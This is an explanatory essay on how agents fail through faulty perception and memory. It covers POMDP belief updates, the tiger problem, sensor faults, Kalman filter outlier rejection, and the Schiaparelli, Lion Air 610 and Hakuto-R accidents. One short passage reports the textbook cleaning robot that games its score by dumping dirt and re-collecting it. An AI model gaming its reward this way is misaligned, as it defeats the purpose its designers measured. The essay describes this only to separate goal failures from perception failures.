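# How Agents Fail Through Faulty Perception and Faulty Memory

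## How an agent forms a picture of its situation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, such as a person, a robot with cameras and motors, or a program that reads files and sends network packets. Few agents can perceive everything relevant to their next decision, so they combine what they sense now with what they remember to form a picture of their situation. When that picture is wrong, even an agent that pursues the right goal and reasons soundly will choose an action suited to a different situation. Control theorists worked on the mathematics of this problem in the 1960s, roboticists later took it up, and it now arises in a new form in agents built on language models.

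*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses an office robot that fetches mail and coffee as its running example. The state is the set of facts that matter to the robot's decision at a given moment, such as where it is, whether mail is waiting, and whether someone has asked for coffee. The observation is what its sensors detect at that moment. From the corridor, the robot cannot tell whether there is mail in the mail room, and even inside the room its sensors sometimes miss mail that is there. In both cases the current observation does not determine the state, a condition called partial observability.

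### The loop from observation to action

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) reduce the agent program to a short loop. The program updates its memory with a new observation, chooses the action that looks best given that memory, and then records the action in memory. Any planning happens when the program chooses the action. The program receives one observation at a time, so anything earlier can influence the choice only through memory.

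Their example is a driver changing lanes. Between glances at the rear-view mirror, the driver has to know whether there is a car in the next lane, but the road ahead looks the same either way. Memory of the last glance helps only when combined with two kinds of background knowledge. The first is how the world changes on its own. For example, an overtaking car will be closer now than a moment ago. The second is how the driver's own actions change things. For example, driving north for five minutes puts the car about five miles further north.

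An error can enter this loop at almost any point before the agent chooses an action. The observation may be inaccurate. The program may misread a good observation, or give it too much or too little weight. Memory may lose or change something between one round and the next. The record of the agent's own action can also be wrong. For example, a robot may send "move forward" to its wheels and record the move as done when the wheels slipped and it stayed where it was. Each of these errors stays in memory and affects how the program interprets the next observation. Even a perfect planner will then choose the best action for the wrong situation.

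Language-model agents run the same loop in text, acting in steps through software tools and reading the results. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the model works from a growing log of past actions and observations, mixed with its own reasoning and whatever it has retrieved from storage. This log serves as the agent's memory. At each step, the model sees only its context, which is the text it receives as input for that step.

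### Failures with other causes

An agent can produce a bad outcome even when its picture of the situation is correct. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a cleaning robot whose designer scores it by the amount of dirt it collects in a shift. The robot can get the highest score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. It perceives the floor correctly, but its goal is faulty.

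An agent can also reason badly from an accurate picture of its situation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines whether poor actions come from inaccurate beliefs about the state, unsuitable preferences among states, or a failure to turn beliefs and preferences into action. In three of its examples, a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then went that way anyway. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that this failure occurs but not how often.

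A wrong general theory of the world is harder to separate from mistakes about the current situation. The textbook distinguishes knowing the rules from seeing the position. A solitaire player knows all the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, while someone starting a new video game may see the entire position on the screen without knowing what the buttons do. In practice, a false belief about the rules soon produces false beliefs about the situation. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing. Evolution built in the false assumption that a ball once grasped stays grasped, so the beetle acts as though it were still holding one.

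Some evidence exists on how failures divide in language-model agents. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to keep track of objects over long tasks, includes an analysis of 400 failed runs by the model GPT-5.4-mini, 100 from each of four families of task. The analysis uses three headings:

- memory-use errors, where the agent's behaviour conflicts with earlier evidence, for instance because it relies on an object's old location
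- contextual reasoning errors, where the relevant history is available and the agent fails to draw the conclusion (it has learned that a key chain and a credit card both belong in one place, and does not infer that the watch goes there too)
- action errors, where the agent has the right object and the right goal and bungles the sequence of moves.

Memory-use errors dominated three of the four families, contextual reasoning errors made up most of the failures in the fourth, and action errors were uncommon in all of them. For this model, then, most failures began before the agent acted. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of judgement. The agent had its full history in context throughout, so another analyst could reasonably classify an ignored correction as a reasoning error.

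### Rationality and omniscience

An agent can act rationally on a false picture of its situation. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man on the Champs-Élysées who sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner passing at 33,000 feet and kills him before he reaches the other side. Russell and Norvig do not consider his decision irrational, since he had no reason to expect the door to fall.

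The pedestrian was rational but not omniscient. An omniscient agent knows how its actions will turn out, while a rational agent picks the action with the best expected result, given everything it has observed so far, what it knows about the environment and the actions open to it. Russell and Norvig add that a pedestrian with a radar for falling doors would do better in the street but would be no more rational. They make the same point about a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. The clock shows the wrong time on arrival, but it is doing as well as it can without any way to perceive the journey.

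A rational agent must also consider, before it acts, what it could find out and how much time and effort that would take. Russell and Norvig argue that a pedestrian who crosses a busy road without looking is irrational, even though they never observed the approaching truck. Crossing was already a bad bet on the evidence the pedestrian had, and looking first was an available action with a better expected result. Ignorance excuses an agent only when the agent could not have learned more with reasonable effort. A designer who leaves out a cheap and necessary sensor has still made a bad decision, even if the machine then makes good ones with the information it has.

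### The standard model

To say how much an agent should find out before it acts, one needs numbers. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, was among the first to treat the problem. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, illustrated it with machine maintenance, where the controller cannot see the inner condition of a machine and has only outputs that bear a probabilistic relation to it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected this work from operations research to AI, and their formulation has six parts:

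- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions open to the agent
- T, the transition model: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- R, the reward: R(s, a) is the expected immediate gain or loss from taking action a in state s
- Ω, the possible observations
- O, the sensor model: O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when the agent has taken action a and the world is now in state s′.

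The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

The sensor model, O, represents partial observability by giving the probability of each observation in each state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives two examples, each with two states and two observations. If the sensor reports the right state 80% of the time, O is 0.8 for the matching observation and 0.2 for the other, so a single reading leaves some doubt. If both states produce the same observation with probability 1, readings don't help the agent tell the states apart.

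Since the agent cannot see the state, it might act on an estimate, a single state that it treats as true. Kaelbling and colleagues show why this can be inadequate. Their example is a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it settles on the more probable floor, it ignores the chance that it is on the other one, so it has no reason to stop and read a sign on the wall. If it takes the average, it places itself between the fifth and sixth floors, where it almost certainly is not. They propose that the agent instead keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state.

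### Updating the belief

A filter is a procedure that revises a belief or estimate with each new observation. In a POMDP, the exact filter follows from the rules of probability and has two steps. Suppose the agent holds belief b, where b(s) is the probability it gives to state s. It takes action a and then receives observation o.

The first step is prediction. Before looking at o, the agent works out where the world has probably gone:

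b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

For each state s′ the world might now be in, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible earlier state by the chance of moving from that state to s′, then adds up the results.

The second step is correction. The agent weighs each predicted state by how well it accounts for the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The update shifts probability from states that make the observation unlikely to states that make it likely. The denominator is the overall probability of receiving o, which is the sum of the numerators over all states. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

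Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises when it stands there, and the other three look alike. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. At either end, a move into the wall leaves it in place. The agent starts out equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. When it moves east, the prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067 for square 1, 0.300 for square 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.300 for square 4. The agent then observes that it is not at the goal, so the correction step removes the 0.333 and scales up the rest to sum to 1, which leaves 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent moves east again and still doesn't observe the goal, its belief in square 4 rises to 0.736. No single observation could distinguish square 4 from squares 1 and 2, so the agent reached this belief by combining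 what it observed with the moves it had made.

Moving tends to make an agent less certain of its position, while observing tends to make it more certain. Spaan describes a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors, where each move carries the robot a slightly uncertain distance. After seeing a door once, the robot is fairly sure it is at a door but cannot tell which one. It moves and sees a door again, which narrows down its position because of how the doors are spaced. After the next move it sees only blank corridor, and its belief spreads over more positions again because the observation was too uninformative to remove the uncertainty the move added.

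A properly computed belief is a good form of memory because it is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that the full record of past actions and observations would give the agent no more information about the current state. The agent can keep the belief and discard the rest. *Belief-State Engine* argues that language-model agents lack exactly this component, and that no amount of reasoning over a raw text log can replace it. This seems right as a description of the usual design but is too strong as a statement of principle. A complete log contains everything that goes into the belief, so a good enough reader could work the belief out, although the usual design has no step that guarantees this happens.

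### The tiger problem

In the best-known small POMDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate optimal behaviour, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other is a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the reward door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which uses 1 point each time and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random.

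At the outset the belief is 0.5 for each side. The agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so prediction changes nothing and correction does all the work:

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

It listens again and hears the tiger on the left a second time:

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second report had pointed to the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would be back at 0.5.

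If the agent assigns probability p to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

| Reports so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door | Immediate value of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | −1 |
| One "left" | 0.85 | −6.5 | −1 |
| Two "left" | 0.97 | +6.7 | −1 |

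After one report, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but it should still not open a door, because a 15% chance of losing 100 outweighs an 85% chance of winning 10. If the agent has only one decision left, opening a door becomes better than listening when its belief about the tiger's location passes 0.90, which takes two agreeing reports. If the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until one side is ahead by two reports, then open the other door.

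The threshold depends on the stakes as much as on the evidence. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were only 10, a belief of 0.85 would justify opening the door. The accuracy of the sensor matters too. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the optimal agent waited until it had heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other. A lead of four already gives a belief of about 0.92, which would be enough for an agent with only one decision left, but an agent with more decisions to come gains from being surer.

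The problem also shows how much uncertainty lowers the reward an agent can expect. With one decision left, an agent that knows where the tiger is can expect 10, while an agent with no idea can do no better than listen and lose 1. In the POMDP model, listening is an action like any other, and its value comes from the better choices that follow it.

Even the optimal agent sometimes opens the tiger's door. When it opens a door, it is 97% sure that the door is safe, so it is wrong about one time in 33. These are cargo-door cases, in which the picture was false but the decision was right on the evidence. An agent that insisted on never making this mistake would listen for ever. The 97% is accurate only because the agent's sensor model is correct and listening really is right 85% of the time. An agent that overestimated its hearing would do the same calculation and open doors too soon.

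### Where the picture goes wrong

Each ingredient of the update formula can fail separately, so the formula gives a way to sort the errors. One ingredient is the observation o. A reading can be wrong, as when a face-recognition program reports person A but person B is in front of the camera. There can also be too few readings, as when the agent opens the door after one report, or has no action available that would distinguish two states that look alike. An observation may also come from someone else, through a message, a document or another agent's claim, and that report can be false. False reports need separate treatment from noise. The errors in the tiger problem are independent of each other, so listening again helps, but someone who is lying or who copied a mistake can repeat the same falsehood any number of times.

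The models T and O set how far an observation should move the belief. If they are wrong, the agent weights its evidence badly. It can adopt a new picture because of one poor reading, or keep an old one despite many correct readings that contradict it.

The last ingredient is the old belief b, which the agent carries over from the previous round. Bad memory causes errors by corrupting this belief. The agent may have lost something it once knew, stored it in altered form, or kept it too long, since a remembered fact becomes less reliable the longer the world has had to change. In the *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* runs, memory-use errors were concentrated in tasks where the agent had to track things that changed. The agent had both the old and the newer evidence in its context but kept acting on the old.

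## Sensors that report the wrong thing

The harm a wrong reading does depends on the kind of error and whether the agent's sensor model accounts for errors of that kind.

### Types of sensor fault

Five kinds of error behave differently enough to need separate names:

- Random noise: each reading misses the true value by a different amount, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.
- Constant bias: every reading is off by the same amount in the same direction, like a kitchen scale that starts from 50 grams when it is empty.
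- A stuck reading: the sensor keeps giving one value, whatever happens to the thing it measures.
- Saturation: the true value goes beyond the sensor's range, and the sensor gives its maximum. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg shows 150 for anyone heavier.
- Dropout: no reading arrives at all.

Taking many readings and averaging them cures only random noise. Suppose each reading is the true value plus a bias b plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n readings then has an expected squared error of

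b² + σ²/n

and more readings shrink only the second term. Take a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too high, with noise of 2 degrees. Averaging a hundred readings cuts the noise to 0.2 degrees and leaves the result 5 degrees too high. In one respect the agent is now worse off, since an agent that models only the noise will take its figure to be good to about 0.2 degrees when the error is 25 times that.

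Averaging readings from a stuck sensor returns the stuck value. Averaging does not correct a saturated sensor either, because its errors all fall in one direction, and its readings do not show how far beyond the range the true value lies. When a sensor drops out, there is nothing to average, and the harm depends on how the software handles the gap. If it marks the reading as missing, the agent can at least tell that it has no new data, but if it fills in the last good value, the agent receives what is in effect a stuck reading.

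Faults also differ in how long they last. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from roughly 450 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot. Two language models sorted the reports, and the researchers settled their disagreements. Hardware failures were the most common kind, including flooded sensors that stopped reporting, but also dead motors and power cuts. The taxonomy separates constant faults from intermittent ones. A thruster that stirs up sediment blocks the view for as long as it runs, whereas two sonar instruments may interfere with each other only at certain points in their clock cycles. An intermittent fault is hard to diagnose because the sensor may work when someone tests it, as Lion Air's engineers found in October 2018.

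### Trusting a sensor too much

Noise does limited harm to an agent that knows how noisy its sensor is. In the tiger problem, where the agent listens before it opens one of two doors, the agent misheard 15% of the time and still came out ahead because its sensor model included that error rate. If its hearing were right only 60% of the time while the model was still set to 85%, the agent would overestimate how reliable its hearing is.

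| Reports, all "left" | Agent's belief | Correct probability | Value the agent expects from opening the right-hand door | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.85 | 0.60 | −6.5 | −34 |
| Two | 0.97 | 0.69 | +6.7 | −24 |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.77 | +9.4 | −15 |

After two reports agree, the agent opens the door. It expects to gain 6.7 points but on average loses about 24, because it meets the tiger in 31% of games instead of 3%. Including the points deducted for listening, it loses about 28 points a game. The same rule would gain about 4 points a game if the agent's hearing really were 85% accurate.

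Each report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by the probability of that report if the tiger is there, divided by its probability if it is not. The agent's model gives a factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, but the correct factor is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The agent therefore shifts its belief more after one report than it should after four. With the correct model and one decision left, an agent would open a door rather than listen again only if one side had at least six more reports than the other.

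The opposite mistake, trusting the hearing too little, does less harm here because the agent loses far more points by meeting the tiger than by listening. If the hearing is 85% accurate and the agent trusts it at 60%, it waits for that lead of six, listens eight or nine times on average and then almost always picks the right door. It still earns about 1.4 points a game. Undertrust could be the worse error in a task where waiting is deadly.

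The readings contain evidence that the sensor model is wrong. Two successive reports should contradict each other about a quarter of the time if the sensor is 85% accurate, and nearly half the time if it is 60% accurate. But the standard update takes the sensor model as given when it interprets each reading, so an agent that only runs the update will never act on this evidence.

### Counting one fault several times

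A sensor model can have the right accuracy for a single reading and still lead the agent to misjudge several readings together. When the agent multiplies the odds by 5.7 for each report, it assumes that the errors are independent, so that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose the agent listens once, records what it hears and plays the recording back. Every playback agrees with the original, even if the original was wrong. If the agent treats each playback as a new report, it counts the same evidence more than once.

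| Times the agent counts one "left" report | Calculated chance that the right-hand door hides the tiger | Expected value it calculates | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 33 | +6.7 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 183 | +9.4 | −6.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 5,800 | +10.0 | −6.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 34 million | +10.0 | −6.5 |

The real chance of error stays at 15%, but the calculated chance shrinks by a factor of roughly 5.7 with each repetition, so a few copies of one doubtful reading are enough to produce near certainty.

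Most real cases lie somewhere between full independence and plain copying, and the way to handle them is to include the possible fault in the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent's hearing is jammed and gives "left" every time, and otherwise it is 85% accurate with independent errors. The probability of n "left" reports in a row is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.85ⁿ if the tiger is on the left

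0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15ⁿ if it is on the right.

If the agent starts at even odds, the correct probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.92 after three "left" reports, then falls to 0.83 after ten and 0.63 after twenty. A working ear would have misheard at least once or twice in twenty attempts, so the longer the unbroken run, the stronger the evidence that the ear is jammed. An agent whose model leaves out jamming becomes more certain that the tiger is on the left with every "left" report.

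### Schiaparelli

In October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars after a sensor stayed at its measurement limit for about a second. Schiaparelli was meant to test entry, descent and landing before a later mission. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the official inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired.

The lander's parachute opened at a height of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As the parachute filled, the lander began to swing beneath it about two and a half times a second. One swing exceeded the range of the motion sensor that measured how fast the lander was turning, and the sensor flagged the reading as saturated. The saturation lasted about one second, longer than ESA expected, according to an ESA statement quoted in Lakdawalla (2016).

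The guidance software calculated the lander's attitude, the direction it was pointing, by adding up its turning rates over time. While the flag was up, the software used the sensor's maximum rate. The lander was really swinging to and fro, so its turns largely cancelled out, but the software was adding up a constant turn in one direction. Its attitude estimate ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging almost upside down. The swinging soon died away and the sensor's readings were good again, but the error stayed because the software built each new estimate on the one before.

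Just under a minute after the parachute opened, the radar altimeter switched on. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis, and it measured it correctly. To turn that distance into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical:

height = distance × cos(angle)

For a lander hanging nearly straight, the cosine is close to 1 and the height is about equal to the distance. For 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a lander 3.7 km up would calculate its height as about 3.6 km below the surface of Mars.

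The software compared the radar data with the data from the motion sensor, and the two did not match for more than five seconds. The designers had planned for a mismatch, but they had assumed the radar would be at fault. Because the lander could not land without radar, they designed the software to keep using it after five seconds. The software then combined a correct distance with a false attitude, and no step in the program checked whether the attitude was wrong.

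Every later decision would have suited a vehicle at or near the ground. The estimated height was below the limit for dropping the parachute, so the software released it together with the rear half of the shell. The braking thrusters then started. The software was set to switch them off based on the lander's estimated energy, the sum of a term for height and a term for speed, and the large negative height met that condition at once. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander started its surface systems, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and it fell for some 34 seconds before hitting the ground at about 540 km/h.

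The lander did not check whether its height estimate was physically possible. A lander in the air cannot have a negative height or drop from 3.7 km to below the ground within a second. The radar echoes also contradicted the attitude estimate, because an upside-down lander's radar would have pointed at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen lists checks of this kind among the recommendations. The inquiry board also believed that the lander might have been able to land even after the saturation, for instance by using the radar to work out which way it was pointing.

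Later tests showed that the motion sensor behaved normally under such conditions, and separate acceleration data confirmed that the lander had turned that fast. The team had wrongly assumed that the sensor's saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds, and nobody measured its duration when the sensor was delivered. If the flag had lasted that long, a single one would have thrown the attitude off by only two or three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded.

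The team also underestimated how violently the parachute would shake the lander, so they never treated saturation as a danger. Their evidence came from computer simulations that varied the conditions from run to run but always used the same parachute model, which left out the way a canopy pulses in and out at supersonic speed. This is another form of double counting, because more runs show more precisely what the model predicts but cannot reveal an error that every run shares. The inquiry therefore called for engineers to add worst-case analysis to such simulations.

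### Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Java on 29 October 2018, about eleven minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the official account in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The faulty reading was of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle by turning with the airflow.

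In its last days the aircraft had two different faults in its left sensor, one after the other. On 26 October the speed and altitude figures began to disappear intermittently from the captain's display because a break in the sensor's wiring opened in the cold and closed in the warm. The aircraft's electronics handled this dropout safely by detecting the bad signal, ignoring it and showing warning flags in place of the numbers. Engineers reset the equipment and the tests passed, but the fault came back when the sensor next got cold.

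On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor, whose signal had been dropping out, with a repaired one that read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft could detect a dropout, but its monitoring circuits missed this constant error because the new sensor's signal was electrically sound.

A test after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer had to move the vane to three positions and record the value at each, but he recorded none. KNKT found that the photographs he offered as evidence showed a different aircraft, and it could not establish whether the test had succeeded. Investigators later tried the same test on a sensor they had deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, and the sensor failed the test. KNKT concluded that the test could also have revealed a bias of 21 degrees.

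The biased reading went to MCAS, a flight-control function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. When the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The aircraft had two sensors and two flight-control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight. That computer took the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side.

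On the accident flight, MCAS used the left sensor. At one point the left sensor gave 18 degrees and the right one gave −3. MCAS treated the left value as the true angle and pushed the nose down, which would have been the right response if the value had been correct. The captain countered with the trim switches on his control wheel. But MCAS pushed the nose down again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after a pilot had used the switches, and because the sensor's error was constant, the angle stayed too high. In the last six and a half minutes MCAS acted more than twenty times, and the captain largely undid its effect each time. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Within a minute the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

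MCAS moved the tail without first comparing its sensor's reading with the other sensor's. The flight recorder stored both values, which differed by 21 degrees from the take-off run to the end of the flight. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports KNKT's finding that relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable to false input. Boeing had an alert for pilots when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020.

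The alert would not have stopped MCAS, since it only showed the pilots a message. But KNKT thought its absence mattered because the same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before with the same biased sensor. That crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. They reported the disagreements in speed and altitude, but not the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft. KNKT thought the crew would most likely have reported a sensor-disagreement message, and the repair procedure for that message would have led the engineers to the sensor.

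The engineers were working from a list of symptoms that looked separate but all came from one vane. Besides activating MCAS, the false angle distorted the captain's speed and altitude figures, set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and triggered a warning about the feel of the controls. On the accident flight, an automatic voice called out low airspeed while the captain's display showed 306 knots. Anyone who took the stall warning and the low-speed call as independent evidence would have counted the same faulty reading twice. Each vane had two electrical pickups, one for the stall-warning system and one for the computer that fed MCAS, but this duplication offered little protection because both measured the position of the same vane.

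Boeing had not looked for this weakness in its safety analysis. It rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a grade below "hazardous", and at that grade the rules did not require the detailed failure analyses that can expose dependence on a single part. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly trim away any unwanted movement. Its simulator trials did not include a false angle-of-attack reading or repeated activations.

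A faulty angle-of-attack sensor does not always cause a crash. *Incident to the Boeing 737 registered F-GZHO and operated by Transavia*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes a February 2018 flight on which a faulty sensor made one pilot's display show a false speed. An alert showed that the two pilots' speeds disagreed, and the full report, *Dysfunction of AOA sensor, alerts during take-off* (2020), records no damage. On an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX flying from Addis Ababa in March 2019, the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the right one gave 15.3. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the aircraft's automatic system commanded the nose down four times before the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed.

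## Estimators that reject correct readings

After Schiaparelli crashed, the inquiry recommended that landing software check whether its estimates make physical sense. Many systems already apply a related check to each sensor reading and discard any that is too far from what they predicted. This protects them against broken sensors as long as the prediction is about right, but otherwise the check discards the readings that could have corrected the prediction.

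### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Navigation systems usually run this check inside a Kalman filter, a method Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and NASA adapted for the Apollo spacecraft. The filter predicts and corrects in the same way as the general belief update, but assumes the belief is a bell curve. Two numbers then describe the whole belief: the estimate x, at the centre of the curve, and the variance P, the square of the standard deviation.

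Consider a lander that tracks only its altitude. The filter has a predicted altitude x with variance P, and it receives a reading z from a sensor whose errors have variance R. The correction step is

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

K is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the gap between prediction and reading that the filter closes. It rises from near 0 to near 1 as the prediction becomes less certain relative to the sensor. Before the next reading, the filter moves x forward using its transition model and adds the process noise Q to P to allow for movement the model leaves out.

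Suppose the predicted altitude is 2,000 m with a standard deviation of 50 m, and the sensor's standard deviation is 20 m. Then the prediction's variance P is 2,500 m², the sensor's variance R is 400 m², and the Kalman gain K is 0.86. If the sensor reads 2,080 m, the estimate moves to 2,069 m and its standard deviation falls from 50 m to about 19 m.

The new variance does not depend on the reading z. The standard deviation would fall to 19 m whether the sensor had read 2,080 m or 5,000 m, so a Kalman filter's estimated uncertainty shrinks even when the reading contradicts its estimate.

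### The outlier test

If the filter's assumptions are right, the gap between reading and prediction has variance P + R. A common test divides the gap by its standard deviation,

|z − x| / √(P + R)

and discards the reading if the result is more than 3. With bell-shaped errors and correct variances, this three-sigma test loses only about one good reading in 370.

In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) call this "editing" and consider it essential for spacecraft, and not only because sensors break. Spacecraft mostly use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships between state and reading with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. A very large gap between the reading and the filter's prediction would take the filter outside the region where those approximations hold.

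Suppose the lander predicts 2,000 m and the sensor reads 5,000 m. The filter's response depends on how much uncertainty it assigns to its prediction.

| Standard deviation of the prediction | Gap in standard deviations | Result of the three-sigma test | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 56 | Discard | 2,000 m |
| 500 m | 6 | Discard | 2,000 m |
| 1,500 m | 2 | Accept | 4,999 m |

Every row has the same reading and the same sensor. If the lander is at 5,000 m, only a filter with a realistic estimate of its own uncertainty accepts the correct reading.

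Overconfidence does less damage without the test, which keeps the estimate at 2,000 m. With a standard deviation of 50 m and no test, the first reading would move the estimate 86% of the way, to 4,586 m, and two more readings of 5,000 m would bring it to within about 150 m of the truth. The filter would still be overconfident, since its standard deviation would by then be 11 m.

A gap of 56 standard deviations is strong evidence that either the sensor or the prediction is wrong, but the test always rejects the sensor's reading. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that delays, which are common with cameras because images take time to process, can make a filter reject an otherwise accurate measurement. If the lander is descending at 100 m/s, an altitude reading that arrives two seconds late will be 200 m too high. In the example, that is 3.7 standard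 deviations, which is enough for the filter to discard the reading.

### Divergence

A filter diverges when its estimate moves away from the truth, or stays far from it, while its calculated variance remains small. The outlier test can prolong this. Each time the filter discards a reading, it skips the correction and P grows only by Q. Suppose Q is 100 m² per reading, which allows for unexplained movements of about 10 m. A reading 3,000 m from the estimate passes the three-sigma test only when the standard deviation reaches about 1,000 m, which takes almost 10,000 readings. At one reading a second, the filter would reject correct data for nearly three hours.

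Even without an outlier test, a filter can diverge if its gain becomes too small. Suppose it assumes that the lander is hovering and sets Q to zero, but the lander is sinking at 1 m/s. If the filter starts with no idea of the altitude, its estimate is the average of all the readings so far. After 100 seconds that average is about 50 m too high, while the calculated standard deviation has shrunk to 2 m. The error keeps growing as long as the lander sinks. Setting Q to 1 m² per second keeps the gain above about 0.05 and limits the error to about 20 m. However, *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) showed that errors can grow without limit and that raising the assumed process noise does not always correct this.

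Very precise sensors can cause overconfidence too. When P is much larger than R, the filter's new estimate nearly matches the reading, and its new variance is close to R. That is correct if the relationship between state and reading is a straight line. If it is curved, the straight-line approximation adds an error that the variance leaves out. Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook describes how the calculated uncertainty then shrinks faster than the real error, until the filter starts to ignore new measurements even when they disagree with it substantially. Space Shuttle engineers dealt with this by "underweighting", or deliberately reducing the gain while the uncertainty is large. The first good readings then change the estimate less, and later ones can still correct it. Underweighting is ad hoc, as the handbook acknowledges, but it was also used on the Artemis I mission to the Moon.

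The order in which a filter processes readings can also make it reject correct ones. If several readings arrive together and the filter applies the most precise one first, the estimate may jump so far that the others fail the test. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend processing all the readings from one moment before changing the estimate. They also warn against feeding one Kalman filter's output into another. The errors in that output persist from one moment to the next, but the second filter treats them as independent, so it counts the same evidence repeatedly and may diverge.

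No extended Kalman filter is guaranteed to stay close to the truth, so NASA's technical bulletin *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends that operators be able to override the outlier test. It also recommends a command that resets the variance without changing the estimate. In the altitude example, resetting the standard deviation to 1,500 m would let the next reading correct the estimate. Both remedies work only if a person or another program detects that the filter is rejecting good data.

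### Hakuto-R Mission 1

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander after the software discarded valid altitude readings. ispace (2023) published its analysis a month later. The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April and was due to touch down about an hour later. On its way to the landing site it passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply as the ground dropped away.

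The measured and estimated altitudes differed by more than the designers had expected, so the software classed the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the altimeter's data from then on. According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129*, which covered the company's briefing, the altimeter, a laser rangefinder, had reported the change correctly.

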